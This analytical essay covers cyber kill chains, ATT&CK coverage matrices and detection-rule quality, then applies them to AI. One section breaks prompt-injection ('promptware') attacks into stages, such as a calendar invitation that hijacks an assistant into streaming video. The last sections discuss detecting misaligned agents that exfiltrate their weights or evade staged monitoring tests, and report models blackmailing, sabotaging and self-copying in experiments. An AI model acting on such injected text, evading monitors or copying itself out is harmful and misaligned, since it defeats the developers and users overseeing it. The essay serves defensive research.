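If the detectors are independent, at least one will sound an alarm in 94% of intrusions, whatever the intruder's speed. Against the slower intruder, only the first two alarms leave enough time to respond, so the company prevents 75% of thefts. Against the faster one, every alarm comes too late and the company prevents none, though it could truthfully report the same detection rate.

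The company could try to slow the intruder down, but delay helps only if it comes after an alarm, since a stronger lock in front of the first sensor gives the guards no extra time. AI also doesn't speed up every stage equally. An AI agent may be able to explore a network in minutes, but it can't copy a large file faster than the connection allows, and the defender can slow the connection. This is one argument for concentrating on a few steps, which *Should defenders guard every stage or the steps an attacker cannot skip?* discusses.

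The company could also respond faster. If software cut off the account within two minutes of any alarm, all four detectors would again give enough warning, and the company would prevent 94% of thefts even by the faster intruder. The drawback is false alarms, which Littlewood and Strigini list among the disadvantages of every added detector. If a company has 100,000 working sessions a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will cut off 100 innocent sessions daily, and staff may soon want to switch the software off. Pausing a session until a person has looked at it is less disruptive than closing it, and interrupts a theft just as well. But somebody still has to review a hundred paused sessions a day carefully enough to notice a real intruder.

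## Do real attacks pass through the stages in order?

An intruder who must pass five stages, each with an independent control that stops half of attempts, succeeds 3.1% of the time. Skipping two stages raises that to 12.5%.

Blocking a single stage stops an attack if the attack needs that stage, even when the attacker takes the stages in an unusual order. Order matters mainly for timing, because a defender who knows it can judge how far an intruder has got and how long is left to respond. People who criticise the kill chain as "linear" often fail to separate the claim that an attacker needs every stage from the claim that the stages come in a fixed order.

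### The objections and the replies

In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, published in the trade publication Dark Reading, Engel (2014) argued that focusing too much on the kill chain model could make a network less secure. Engel thought its seven stages covered only a small part of what attackers do in breaches like the ones that had recently hit Target, JPMorgan and Home Depot. Two weeks later, Mason (2014) defended the model in the same publication. In *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*, Mason wrote that some of the most successful security teams had good reasons for using it.

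Engel dismissed reconnaissance, weaponisation and delivery because attackers carry them out where security staff can't directly influence them. That is true of weaponisation and mostly true of reconnaissance, but defenders can block delivery, as Lockheed's team did when it stopped the zero-day email of March 2009.

A stronger objection is that the exploitation stage matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and the installation stage only if the attacker uses malware. Someone who logs in remotely with a stolen password may use neither. The intruders who entered Lockheed's own network in 2011 used a business partner's valid credentials, which supports Engel's objection.

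Infosecurity Magazine's *Fixating on the Kill Chain Model is Misleading* similarly complains that the model deals almost entirely with what happens before an attacker crosses the perimeter (the boundary of a company's network), and that a strategy based on it is almost exclusively preventive. This goes too far, since the matrix in the 2011 kill chain paper listed ways to detect an attacker at every stage, including the last. The article recommends ATT&CK because it covers what attackers do once inside. ATT&CK now starts with reconnaissance, so the two schemes overlap more than they used to.

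The model also fits insiders badly. An employee doesn't need to send the company a malicious file or install a backdoor to return. In *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, presented at the Black Hat security conference, Malone (2016) quoted the FBI's Patrick Reidy, who thought the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". Malone also quoted another specialist's remark that every attacker is now a potential insider. The problem therefore extends beyond employees, because an outsider with a stolen password can skip many of the same stages. Malone responded by expanding the chain and continuing to use it.

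Engel's last objection concerned the gap between "command and control" and the final stage, "actions on objectives". He argued that attackers get in relatively quickly, but that the final stage can take months and thousands of small steps. He advised anyone who must use the chain to concentrate on that stage and look for slight changes in how users and computers behave. His company, LightCyber, worked on this kind of behavioural analysis, so he had a commercial interest in the advice, but Steve Adegbite of Lockheed had already set much the same priority in 2013.

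Many practitioners seem to have dealt with these objections by using the model loosely. *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024) draws on fieldwork in several countries between 2018 and 2023, including interviews with security staff and two years of observing them at work. Muller found that later models divide attacks differently but still match what attackers do with measures against it. The head of a European emergency response team said in an interview that the kill chain is "not just a model" but a way of thinking.

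This defence is reasonable, but it gives up a good deal by replacing the original claim about blocking one stage, which could be wrong about a particular attack, with a way of thinking that can't be wrong. Muller also criticises this way of thinking because the categories shape what defenders regard as dangerous. An analyst who looks for seven kinds of behaviour may overlook an eighth.

### The Unified Kill Chain

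In *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University, Pols checked the stages against a set of attacks, which neither Engel nor Infosecurity Magazine did. Pols compared and combined existing models, including Lockheed's chain and ATT&CK, then revised the result based on how well it described attacks. The first three cases came from the red team at Fox-IT, a Dutch security company. A red team attacks an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. Pols then examined attacks by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

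The result was the Unified Kill Chain, which has 18 phases. Eight are about getting a foothold, six about spreading through the network, and four about reaching the goal. The phases have an expected order, but Pols concluded that attackers may skip some, repeat others or go through them out of order.

Social engineering, which means tricking people, is a separate phase in Pols's model, so an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password can skip the exploitation phase. Attackers most naturally repeat phases while spreading through the network, because each computer they reach gives them another view of it and perhaps more passwords to steal.

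Pols concluded that trying to stop every attack as early as possible is a poor strategy, because an attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses the controls that defenders have put there. Defenders would do better to concentrate on phases that occur often or that the attacker's route depends on.

The sample was small, and one company's staff carried out three of the attacks. BSidesLV's speaker page, *Paul Pols*, describes him as a technical lead among Fox-IT's ethical hackers, so he was studying his own employer's attacks. His cases are therefore not enough to estimate how often attackers in general skip a phase. But a single case of an attacker skipping a phase is enough to refute the claim that every attacker needs every stage.

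### Why the public record doesn't show the order

The ATT&CK entries that MITRE publishes for real campaigns are hard to use as a much larger sample. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) examined these entries in STIX, the machine-readable format in which MITRE distributes them. It found that they list the techniques attackers used, but not the order in which they used them or which actions made others possible. Any such details are in the written descriptions, where a program can't readily extract them. Also, only 43% of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in even one campaign.

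To compare campaigns anyway, Ferraz and colleagues had to impose an order. They assigned each technique to the earliest tactic it belongs to, running from Reconnaissance to Impact, and then looked for sequences that campaigns shared. They found no reusable pattern. They warn that the sorted lists don't record how the attacks unfolded, so this result doesn't mean that real attacks are disorderly. Any campaign would appear to pass through the tactics in order once sorted this way.

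This problem affects other research too. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024), a study of how to identify hacking groups from their habits, arranges the techniques in each threat report in the order of the Unified Kill Chain and then analyses the sequences. This may well show which techniques a group prefers in each phase, but it can't be evidence that groups follow the phases in order, because the order came from the Unified Kill Chain.

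Ferraz and colleagues did find that dependencies matter. When they tried to reproduce two real campaigns, ShadowRay and Soft Cell, with MITRE's attack-simulation software, the simulations worked reliably only after they had reconstructed the missing order, dependencies and conditions. The catalogue that MITRE compiles mainly from published reports loses most of this information, but a computer's activity logs often preserve it, and several research systems use such logs to reconstruct attacks.

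### Recording branches instead of stages

The guide to Attack Flow, a format for recording how the actions in an attack connect, opens with a 2015 quotation from John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE, began the project in 2022. According to its *Attack Flow v3* (2022), defenders usually tracked one action at a time, although attackers usually combine several.

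Each action in an Attack Flow diagram is a box, and an arrow from one box to another means that the second action could not go ahead until the first had succeeded. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense distinguishes this from one action merely happening before the other. Suppose an intruder reads the staff directory on Monday and steals an administrator's password on Tuesday. There should be an arrow between the two if the intruder learned from the directory whom to target, but not if the intruder read it only out of curiosity.

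The diagrams can also branch. An OR joins alternatives, any one of which is enough for the attack to continue, and an AND joins actions that must all succeed. A branch can also show what the attacker does after a failure. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker who fails to get a password with a deceptive email tries another way to find one. Another example is NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. It had two ways to gain higher privileges on a computer, and could use one, both or neither depending on the privileges it already had.

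With these rules, a defender can work out what a control would achieve. Imagine an intruder who can enter a network through a malicious attachment OR a stolen password, and must then reach the file server AND find the key to the encrypted records before copying anything useful. Blocking attachments doesn't stop this intruder, who can still use the password, but protecting either the server or the key does. In general, blocking one alternative achieves little unless the defender also blocks the others, whereas blocking one joint requirement is enough.

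However, the diagram is only as good as the defender's knowledge of the alternatives. A flow drawn from a single incident shows the route the attacker took, but rarely the others that were available. An action may look indispensable simply because it worked the first time and the attacker had no reason to try anything else.

The latest version does not solve this. In July, Cunningham and Robbins (2026) announced in *Attack Flow* that AI can now draft a diagram from a written report. A separate machine-learning tool suggests techniques the analyst may have missed, based on which ones often occur alongside those already in the diagram. This saves time, but it could fill a gap with what attackers usually do and make unusual attacks look more ordinary than they were. Cunningham and Robbins expect teams to check the draft against the original evidence. The new version also covers ATLAS, MITRE's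 catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so one diagram can combine an attack on a model with an ordinary intrusion.

### Seven stages for attacks through a language model

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) preferred ATT&CK to a kill chain for AI, arguing that attackers don't always follow the chain and that its broad stages are hard to link to particular defences. It also warned that a kill chain might be too simple for the variety of risks from the most advanced AI systems.

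*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on applications that use language models into stages. These attacks begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into material a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow them because language models can't reliably tell instructions from data. The paper uses "promptware" for instructions that make a model behave like malware.

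The paper divides such attacks into seven stages and applies them to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Counting the entries in its table of cases shows how often each stage occurred.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions reach the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or its instructions forbid | 33 |
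| Reconnaissance | The attack finds out which files and tools the application can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond a single use, for example in the application's memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker keeps sending new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attack steals data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

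Thirteen cases had four stages, nine had five, and none had more. These 22 cases match the count in Brodt and colleagues' breakdown by period, but they report at least 21 cases with four or more stages in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction.

Four stages is an easy threshold to reach, so the 22 attacks that met it don't strongly support a long chain. Each of the 22 has initial access, privilege escalation and an action on the objective. The fourth stage is always persistence or lateral movement, and the nine longest attacks have one more stage. Passing through at least four stages therefore means only that an attack either spread or lasted beyond one use.

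An attack on Google's assistant succeeded without two of the stages, reconnaissance and command and control. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same researchers for the website Lawfare, describes how instructions in the title of a calendar invitation led the assistant to start a Zoom call and secretly stream video of the user. The invitation stayed in the user's calendar, which counts as persistence, and starting Zoom, a separate application, counts as lateral movement.

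The order also differs from Lockheed's 2011 model, in which an intruder researches the target before doing anything else. Promptware does its reconnaissance after getting in, by having the language model report on its surroundings. Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

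They do say that kill chain coverage has increased steadily, with the average number of stages rising from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in 2025 and January 2026. Most of that increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. Part of the increase is probably real, since AI applications have gained memories and permissions that attacks can exploit. But many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish attacks that go further than previous ones.

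The researchers call the 36 cases "prominent" but give no rule for including one, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general. The attacker also achieved something in every case. Without failed attacks, the sample can show that attackers managed without a stage, but not how often blocking a stage would have stopped them.

In each case, also, a person used a model to attack somebody or to get something out of an application, and no model was pursuing an aim of its own. A misaligned model wouldn't need anyone to plant instructions or persuade it to ignore its training, so the two most common stages before the final one would largely disappear. The study is good evidence about how outsiders exploit language models, but we can infer very little from it about what a misaligned model would do.

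### What is left without the order

A list of stages is still useful as a checklist of things an attacker may want to do. Brodt and colleagues used theirs to sort the available defences, and found many against initial access and privilege escalation, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. A defender who thought only about prompt injection might not have noticed this imbalance. But defenders can't set priorities from the checklist alone. Only one of the 36 attacks used reconnaissance, so filling that gap first would probably be a mistake.

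Some steps must also still happen in order. An attacker can't copy out a file without first getting access to it, whatever else happens in between. Much of Lockheed's method of working backwards from a captured backdoor therefore still works, because an analyst who sees the later action can infer the earlier one.

The analyst does have to be sure that the dependency is real. Brodt and colleagues say that command and control requires persistence, and both of the cases they count as command and control had it. In at least two other cases, however, the attackers controlled the computer in a different way, through ordinary malware that they used the model to install. An analyst who inferred from the remote control that somebody had tampered with the model's memory would have searched in the wrong place.

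Without a fixed order, defenders also learn less from the type of action about how much time is left. An intruder may explore the network as a first step or near the end, on the last server before the theft. Staff who treat every such alarm as an early warning will sometimes respond too slowly. They need to know what the account can already reach, which they can't tell from a stage number.

One control can therefore break the chain only if the attack needs the function it blocks and the attacker has no substitute for that function. A perfect defence against lateral movement would have made no difference to 25 of the 36 promptware cases. In the other 11, it would have prevented the spread, but an attacker who had already reached someone's private data might still have stolen it.

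## Does a fully covered attack matrix mean a well-defended network?

If attackers don't follow a fixed order, defenders can try to be ready for everything an attacker might do at any point. ATT&CK seems well suited to this because MITRE has already listed the techniques. A security team can mark each technique green if it has some way to detect or prevent it, and red if it doesn't. The result is a coverage matrix, and the percentage of green cells is the team's coverage.

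A fully covered attack matrix doesn't mean that the network is well defended. A cell is often marked as covered just because somebody has labelled at least one detection rule with the technique's name. That rule may recognise one way of carrying out the technique and miss the rest, or raise so many false alarms that nobody reads them. Nobody has a good rule for some techniques, so a team that insists on covering every cell may end up worse off than one that leaves some uncovered.

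### What security products covered in 2022

The most detailed evidence comes from *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), in which Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied software that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. This software relies mostly on rules, which are search queries that analysts write to match suspicious activity, such as someone using a Windows program to delete the system's logs. The software raises an alert when a rule matches. Analysts also tag each rule with the ATT&CK techniques they think it detects, and Virkud and colleagues counted a technique as covered if at least one rule had its tag.

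The study used the rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and from Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. All the rules date from October 2022, and the study's version of ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

| Ruleset | Tagged rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by highly rated rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (severity) |
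| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (criticality) |

The last column leaves out rules that their developers rated low or medium. Analysts usually have more alerts than they can investigate and are likely to start with the highest-rated ones, so this column is probably closer to what a busy team gets from the product.

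However, the ratings measure different things. Splunk and Elastic publish risk scores, which combine the damage an attack could do with the likelihood that the alert is real. Carbon Black publishes only severity, which reflects the damage alone. Coverage fell by about half for two products because of this difference, so the table does not show that Carbon Black's rules were better.

These figures are from 2022, and the vendors have had four years to change their rules. The ATT&CK catalogue has also grown. A product that covered 105 techniques scored 55% in 2022. If it still covered the same 105, it would score 46% against the 227 in the October 2026 catalogue, although its customers' networks would be no less secure.

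Coverage was often thin, which a coverage matrix doesn't show because it uses the same green for one rule as for many. In each commercial product, between 10% and 13% of all ATT&CK techniques had exactly one rule. These made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the techniques the product covered. Carbon Black, by contrast, had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through the operating system's own trusted programs.

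Coverage was also uneven. ATT&CK then listed nine techniques for exfiltration, the tactic closest to a model copying out its weights. Together, the three commercial products covered four of the nine, and only one was covered by all three. These products watch individual computers and may be the wrong ones to check for exfiltration coverage, since data leaving a company also crosses its network. Virkud and colleagues tried to include network monitoring products, but found that those products' public rules had far fewer ATT&CK tags.

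### Why some cells stay red

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques (28%). Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and worked out likely reasons for the missing rules. The counts below add up to more than 53 because some techniques have more than one reason.

| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known ways of detecting it don't work well | 21 | Malicious code that runs only under conditions its author chose |
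| It targets systems other than the monitored computers | 13 | Taking over cloud servers |
| Detection depends on the customer's own software | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's advice on detecting it was vague | 9 | Copying data from a store of device settings |
| It happens on other organisations' platforms | 8 | Researching a company through social media |
| Detection requires linking several events | 4 | Altering a company's cloud computers |
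| It involves hardware or similarly low-level behaviour | 3 | Attaching a new device |
| It involves removable storage | 3 | Copying files from a USB stick |
| It depends on how people behave | 1 | Tricking someone into giving away information |
| Unknown | 2 | Reading information saved in a browser |

MITRE had warned that the suggested detection was ineffective for 14 of the 21 techniques in the largest group, often because it would raise too many false alarms. A vendor could still write a rule for such a technique and mark it as covered, but its customers would get more alerts and have less time for each one. Virkud and colleagues therefore doubt that coverage is a sound measure of security, since reaching 100% could mean accepting worse rules.

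In October 2025, MITRE replaced its old detection notes with entries it calls detection strategies and analytics, so fewer techniques may have vague advice now than in 2022. Better advice still won't help a company see who has been reading its employees' social media profiles.

### One threat, several labels

Two analysts can give the same behaviour different tags. Virkud and colleagues searched the commercial rules for named threats, such as hacking groups, malware or software flaws, and found 37 that appeared in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products had any technique tags in common, and the tags matched completely for only one threat.

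Some disagreement is to be expected, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. This could explain why the three products used a total of 14 techniques for a group called FIN7, with no overlap.

It can't explain cases where the rules look for the same thing. Splunk and Elastic each had a rule to detect someone using certain options with a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. The rules were nearly identical, but Splunk tagged its rule as exfiltration and Elastic tagged its own as command and control. An analyst investigating a break-in might conclude from Splunk's alert that the intruder was stealing data, and from Elastic's that they were trying to control the computer.

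Vendors were not always consistent in how they tagged their own rules either. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware, and one would fire on everything the other did and more. Only the broader rule had a tag for password theft.

One MITRE employee told the researchers that this variety might be a good thing. That view is reasonable when experienced analysts use the tags to explain an alert, because one action can serve several purposes. But the variety makes coverage percentages hard to compare. Two products can both be marked as covering a technique while detecting different threats, and they can also tag the same threat with different techniques.

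### How to turn a matrix green

One weak rule is enough to mark a cell of the matrix as covered. Splunk had a rule that fired whenever somebody used either of two common download programs. People often use these programs for ordinary work, so Splunk gave the rule a confidence score of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1. Splunk was open about the rule's weakness, but the rule counts as much towards coverage as the best one in the product.

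A single rule can also turn several cells green. About 15% of the commercial rules had more than one tag, and one of Splunk's had six, spanning five tactics. That rule looks for a broad kind of behaviour, so the tags are defensible, and Splunk had other rules for most of the six techniques. But if a rule with several tags were the only one for those techniques and its query broke, all their cells would stay green even though no working rule could detect them.

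A coverage target also encourages teams to do the easy techniques first. Suppose a team has time to write 20 new rules. Writing one for each of 20 uncovered techniques raises coverage by about nine percentage points, however rarely attackers use them. Coverage doesn't change if the team instead writes all 20 for techniques that are already covered but that attackers use constantly.

Virkud and colleagues found that the three vendors focused on much the same techniques, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). We would expect this overlap if the vendors all started with the easiest techniques or if they all started with the ones attackers use most, and we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

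Rules can stop working without anyone changing the matrix. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reported on research that found 47% of 14,652 threat detections needed fixing and one in three of the relevant ATT&CK techniques had gaps. A broken rule normally keeps its tag, so its cell stays green until somebody tests the rule.

Some rules could never have worked because the logs they search don't contain the necessary information. A practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for the SANS Institute, describes an analyst who searched a company's web traffic logs for file hashes. Those logs don't record hashes, so the search could not have found anything. The logs were arriving and the software was running, but nobody had checked whether the logs included hashes.

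Vendors have an interest in high numbers. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 that had used ATT&CK in their advertising, and 12 of the advertisements they collected were about MITRE's own evaluations. In these evaluations, MITRE imitates the known behaviour of attackers, such as the group Turla in 2023, and records how each product responds. A perfect score therefore means only that the product did well against the steps in that exercise, which is much less than covering all of ATT&CK.

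According to an announcement on the industry news site SecuritySenses, CrowdStrike, a large security company, achieved 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives in MITRE's 2025 evaluations. This is better evidence than a coverage percentage because it comes from running attacks and observing the results. It also covers prevention and false alarms. If false alarms weren't counted, a product could score well by raising an alert at everything. But the result applies only to the behaviour MITRE chose to imitate. Virkud and colleagues cite another test in which eleven products each faced four attack scenarios, and every product missed at least one.

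MITRE has tried to discourage misuse of its work by saying that its evaluations have no winners and that not all techniques are equally important. It also advises people not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist or shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. Even so, staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

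However, vendors were not writing rules just to fill the matrix. All three left around half of ATT&CK uncovered, when they could have written one poor rule for every technique and advertised full coverage. Technical and marketing staff at one vendor welcomed the study, partly because they wanted analysts' reports for buyers to put less emphasis on coverage.

### Does higher coverage make a network safer?

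Most research on ATT&CK doesn't answer this question. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 peer-reviewed papers. The largest group, 126 papers, was about threat intelligence, which often means using software to identify techniques in reports of attacks. Another 73 were about threat hunting, where analysts search a network for intruders that the usual defences have missed. Others used ATT&CK to simulate attacks, assess risks or plan responses to incidents.

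Most of the tests in these papers are controlled experiments. Researchers run a tool or an algorithm on a dataset or a simulated attack, then measure how accurate it is, how many false alarms it raises or how long it takes to detect something. Other papers use case studies, simulations or, less often, interviews with experts.

These methods can show that a program labels techniques correctly or that a detector finds a staged attack, but not whether a company that raises its coverage from 50% to 80% will have fewer break-ins or lose less in each one. Jiang and colleagues credit ATT&CK with improving response times and reducing the impact of breaches, but most of the measures they describe assess how well tools perform. Roy and colleagues had already noted in their 2023 survey the lack of studies testing ATT&CK-based intrusion detection in real settings.

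Some research relies on untested assumptions about coverage. One paper that Jiang and colleagues reviewed used the percentage of ATT&CK covered as a measure of how well a system detected advanced attackers. Virkud and colleagues mention two research systems, HOLMES and RapSheet, whose designers assumed that the underlying security product would raise alerts for every tactic. That is unlikely in practice. When Virkud and colleagues removed Splunk's low- and medium-risk rules, for example, no rules for reconnaissance remained.

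A direct test would be difficult because researchers would have to compare many companies' coverage with their later losses, and allow for the fact that a bank attracts more capable attackers than a bakery. A company with better detection would also discover more of its break-ins, so it might appear less secure than a company that noticed nothing. Without such a test, there is little reason to believe that a given percentage of coverage corresponds to a particular level of safety.

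### What a coverage map is good for

The case for coverage maps is stronger if nobody treats them as a score. ATT&CK gives defenders a common vocabulary, so an analyst who sees an unfamiliar alert can look up what the attacker may be trying to do. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends using ATT&CK's labels in threat reports for much the same reason. Despite their criticisms, Virkud and colleagues call ATT&CK "a fantastic knowledge base". They could detect the vendors' disagreements only because all the vendors used the same catalogue.

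A coverage map can also reveal gaps. Red cells, which mark techniques that none of the company's rules is meant to detect, are more informative for this purpose than green cells, because the rule behind a green cell may not work.

The 53 uncovered techniques are uncovered for different reasons, and the reason behind a red cell suggests what a company can do about it. If detection depends on the company's own software, the company probably has to write the rule itself, because no vendor knows enough about its systems. If the attack targets cloud servers, the company may need a different product. If the attack takes place on somebody else's website, the company can give up on detecting it there and concentrate on a later step.

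Buying a second product may also fill some gaps. Together, the three commercial products covered 138 of the 191 techniques, or 72%, compared with 55% for the best one alone. It is hard to say whether this would be worth the cost, because the additional rules might be weak and someone would have to deal with their alerts.

A red cell isn't always a weakness, though. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean* (2026) points out that a company that gets very good at blocking lateral movement may cut attackers off from whole groups of other techniques. For instance, a missing rule for some rare way of copying data from a database server matters much less if an intruder can't reach that server from an employee's computer, but a team working only from the coverage matrix would still write the rule.

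The main weakness of the coverage matrix as a guide to spending is that it gives every technique a same-sized cell, whether an attacker can easily do without that technique or has no alternative to it. Promptware attacks could usually succeed without lateral movement, as the last section explained, but other attacks may depend on it. Defenders have to use another source to find out which techniques an attack can't do without.

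### Counting the ways to perform a technique

MITRE has tried to make the green cells more informative. In September, *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) announced a new method from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. For each technique, the method measures how many variations a company can detect and how good those detections are.

Feffer calls each way an implementation, meaning "a behaviorally distinct way of executing an ATT&CK technique". For example, Windows uses scheduled tasks to run programs at set times, and attackers use them to run malicious ones. An attacker can create the task with a command-line program, a script, a file that defines the task, or a direct change to Windows's settings database. The resulting task is the same, but each way leaves different traces, so a rule that detects one may miss the others.

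The measure is a simple fraction:

implementation coverage = known implementations that the rules can detect ÷ all known implementations

In Feffer's hypothetical example, a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations. Implementation coverage for that technique is therefore 2/8, but its cell on an ordinary coverage matrix would be green.

This fraction counts each implementation equally, but attackers may prefer some to others, so it can differ from the probability of detecting an attack. If attackers used all eight implementations equally often, the two good rules would detect 25% of attempts. If nine attempts in ten used one of the two implementations that the company can detect, the rules would detect 90%. If attackers knew which two those were, the rules might detect nothing. A company therefore also needs to know which implementations its attackers prefer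 and how much they know about its defences.

The quality of a detection has two parts, robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate what the rule looks for. A rule that looks for a file name isn't robust, because an attacker can change a file name as easily as a hash, which is at the bottom of the pyramid of pain. A rule is harder to avoid if it looks for something the system has to do whenever anyone performs the technique.

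A company that tests its rules can easily miss this difference. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), from the security company's series on detection, discusses two public rules for the same behaviour: an intruder finding out who is logged in to which computers. One rule depends on details of a specific tool, and the other on the behaviour itself. A company that tested both with that tool would see two alerts and might conclude that the rules were equally good.

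Precision is how well the rule distinguishes malicious activity from normal activity, and it often conflicts with robustness. An alert for every new scheduled task would be hard for an attacker to avoid, but it would also go off whenever ordinary software scheduled an update. Alerting only on the exact name of a known malicious task would almost never cause a false alarm, but an attacker could avoid detection by renaming the task.

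The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built a calculator that reads rules in Sigma's format and produces all three measures automatically. It needs a list of implementations, which the researchers compiled from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public set of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques. They used a language model to turn this material into structured descriptions. The calculator also needs information on which logs record which actions, and so far Feffer describes this work for only two sources of Windows logs.

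The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules for one of those sources, the Windows Security logs, and concluded that ATT&CK tags alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. According to the Center's *Blog Posts* page, a second study looked at the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China. It found that high coverage of the group's techniques could hide gaps in which implementations of them were covered, as well as rules that were neither robust nor precise. Volt Typhoon is known for using the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, which makes it a better comparison for an AI agent than a group that brings its own malware.

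The new method is a clear improvement, if only because it is harder to game. Tagging one poor rule with six techniques no longer raises measured coverage much if the calculator checks what the rule looks for. The method should also catch some rules that search for information their logs don't contain.

One remaining problem is that the robustness and precision scores come from a standard table the researchers drew up, so they can't reflect what is normal on a particular network. A command that would be highly suspicious in a law firm may run every hour at a software company. Virkud and colleagues wanted security teams to share records of which rules raise false alarms in practice, and those records would be a useful check on the table.

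The other problem is that the fraction includes only known implementations. A company that detects eight out of eight may still miss a ninth. This is tolerable for a technique that thousands of attackers have used for years, because defenders have had many chances to see the different ways of carrying it out. It is a much bigger problem for behaviour that has hardly ever happened.

### A catalogue of things nobody has seen

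MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that ATT&CK contains only information that has been repeatedly verified. The catalogue may therefore lack new attacker behaviour, but someone has used each technique in it, so a company that covers one is at least defending against something that happens.

By contrast, many entries in a catalogue of what misaligned models might do would come from experiments or people's imagination. MITRE's ATLAS isn't such a catalogue, since it covers attacks on AI systems, not misbehaviour by them. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense described a new ATLAS filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. A catalogue of AI misbehaviour could usefully copy this by separating what a model has done in ordinary use, what it has done only in a test, and what somebody merely thinks it could do. Otherwise, a defender could not tell whether a green cell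 protects against a known danger or a speculative one.

A coverage percentage would mean even less than it does for ATT&CK. Suppose a developer lists 20 ways a model could misbehave and has a control for 18 of them, which is 90% coverage. If somebody then thinks of 20 more and the developer has no controls for them, coverage drops to 45%, even though the model and the controls haven't changed. The developer could get back to 90% by deciding that the new ideas were too far-fetched to include.

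Counting implementations would be difficult too, because MITRE's list depends on examples that don't yet exist for most of this behaviour. A developer could create some by putting a model in a sealed environment, giving it a reason to misbehave, and recording the different ways it does so. That would be better than having staff imagine them, but the list would cover only that model's methods, and a more capable successor might find others.

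Precision would probably be the hardest part. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique "ambiguous" when its visible traces aren't enough to show whether the intent is malicious. That describes most of what an AI agent does when it works on research at its developer. It reads files, starts jobs on expensive chips and moves large amounts of data because people ask it to, so hardly any of these actions would be suspicious on its own.

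The Center for Threat-Informed Defense resolves ambiguity by looking at context, such as what else was happening at the time and what came before and after. AI developers have an advantage because they usually know what task an agent was given and can keep a complete record of its actions. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake that instead started a job on a thousand chips would stand out, much as the intruder at Lockheed did in 2011. The advantage is smaller when the task is open-ended, because almost any action might be part of it.

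Developers can measure a detection rule's false alarms quite well, because agents do an enormous amount of ordinary work and a new rule can be run on the records. Missed attacks are harder to measure, because a developer has few or no real attacks to count and has to stage them. If a rule detected all 50 attempts in staged tests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit would apply only to attempts that resembled the staged ones, and a model trying to avoid detection would have good reason to try something different.

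## Into what stages have self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment been divided?

An AI agent that its developer uses internally can skip most of Lockheed's seven stages. To decide where to put their controls, defenders therefore have to divide the last stage, "actions on objectives", into smaller steps.

People who guard against human insiders faced this problem long before AI developers did. AI researchers have since divided these attempts in at least four ways, only some of which contain anything a developer can block: as a sequence of events, a set of abilities, a list of routes to harm, or a combination of means, motive and opportunity.

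### Is a misaligned model like a disloyal employee?

In a memo, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now have the two features that define an insider, authorised access and the ability to do damage with it. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves. The memo therefore calls the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders.

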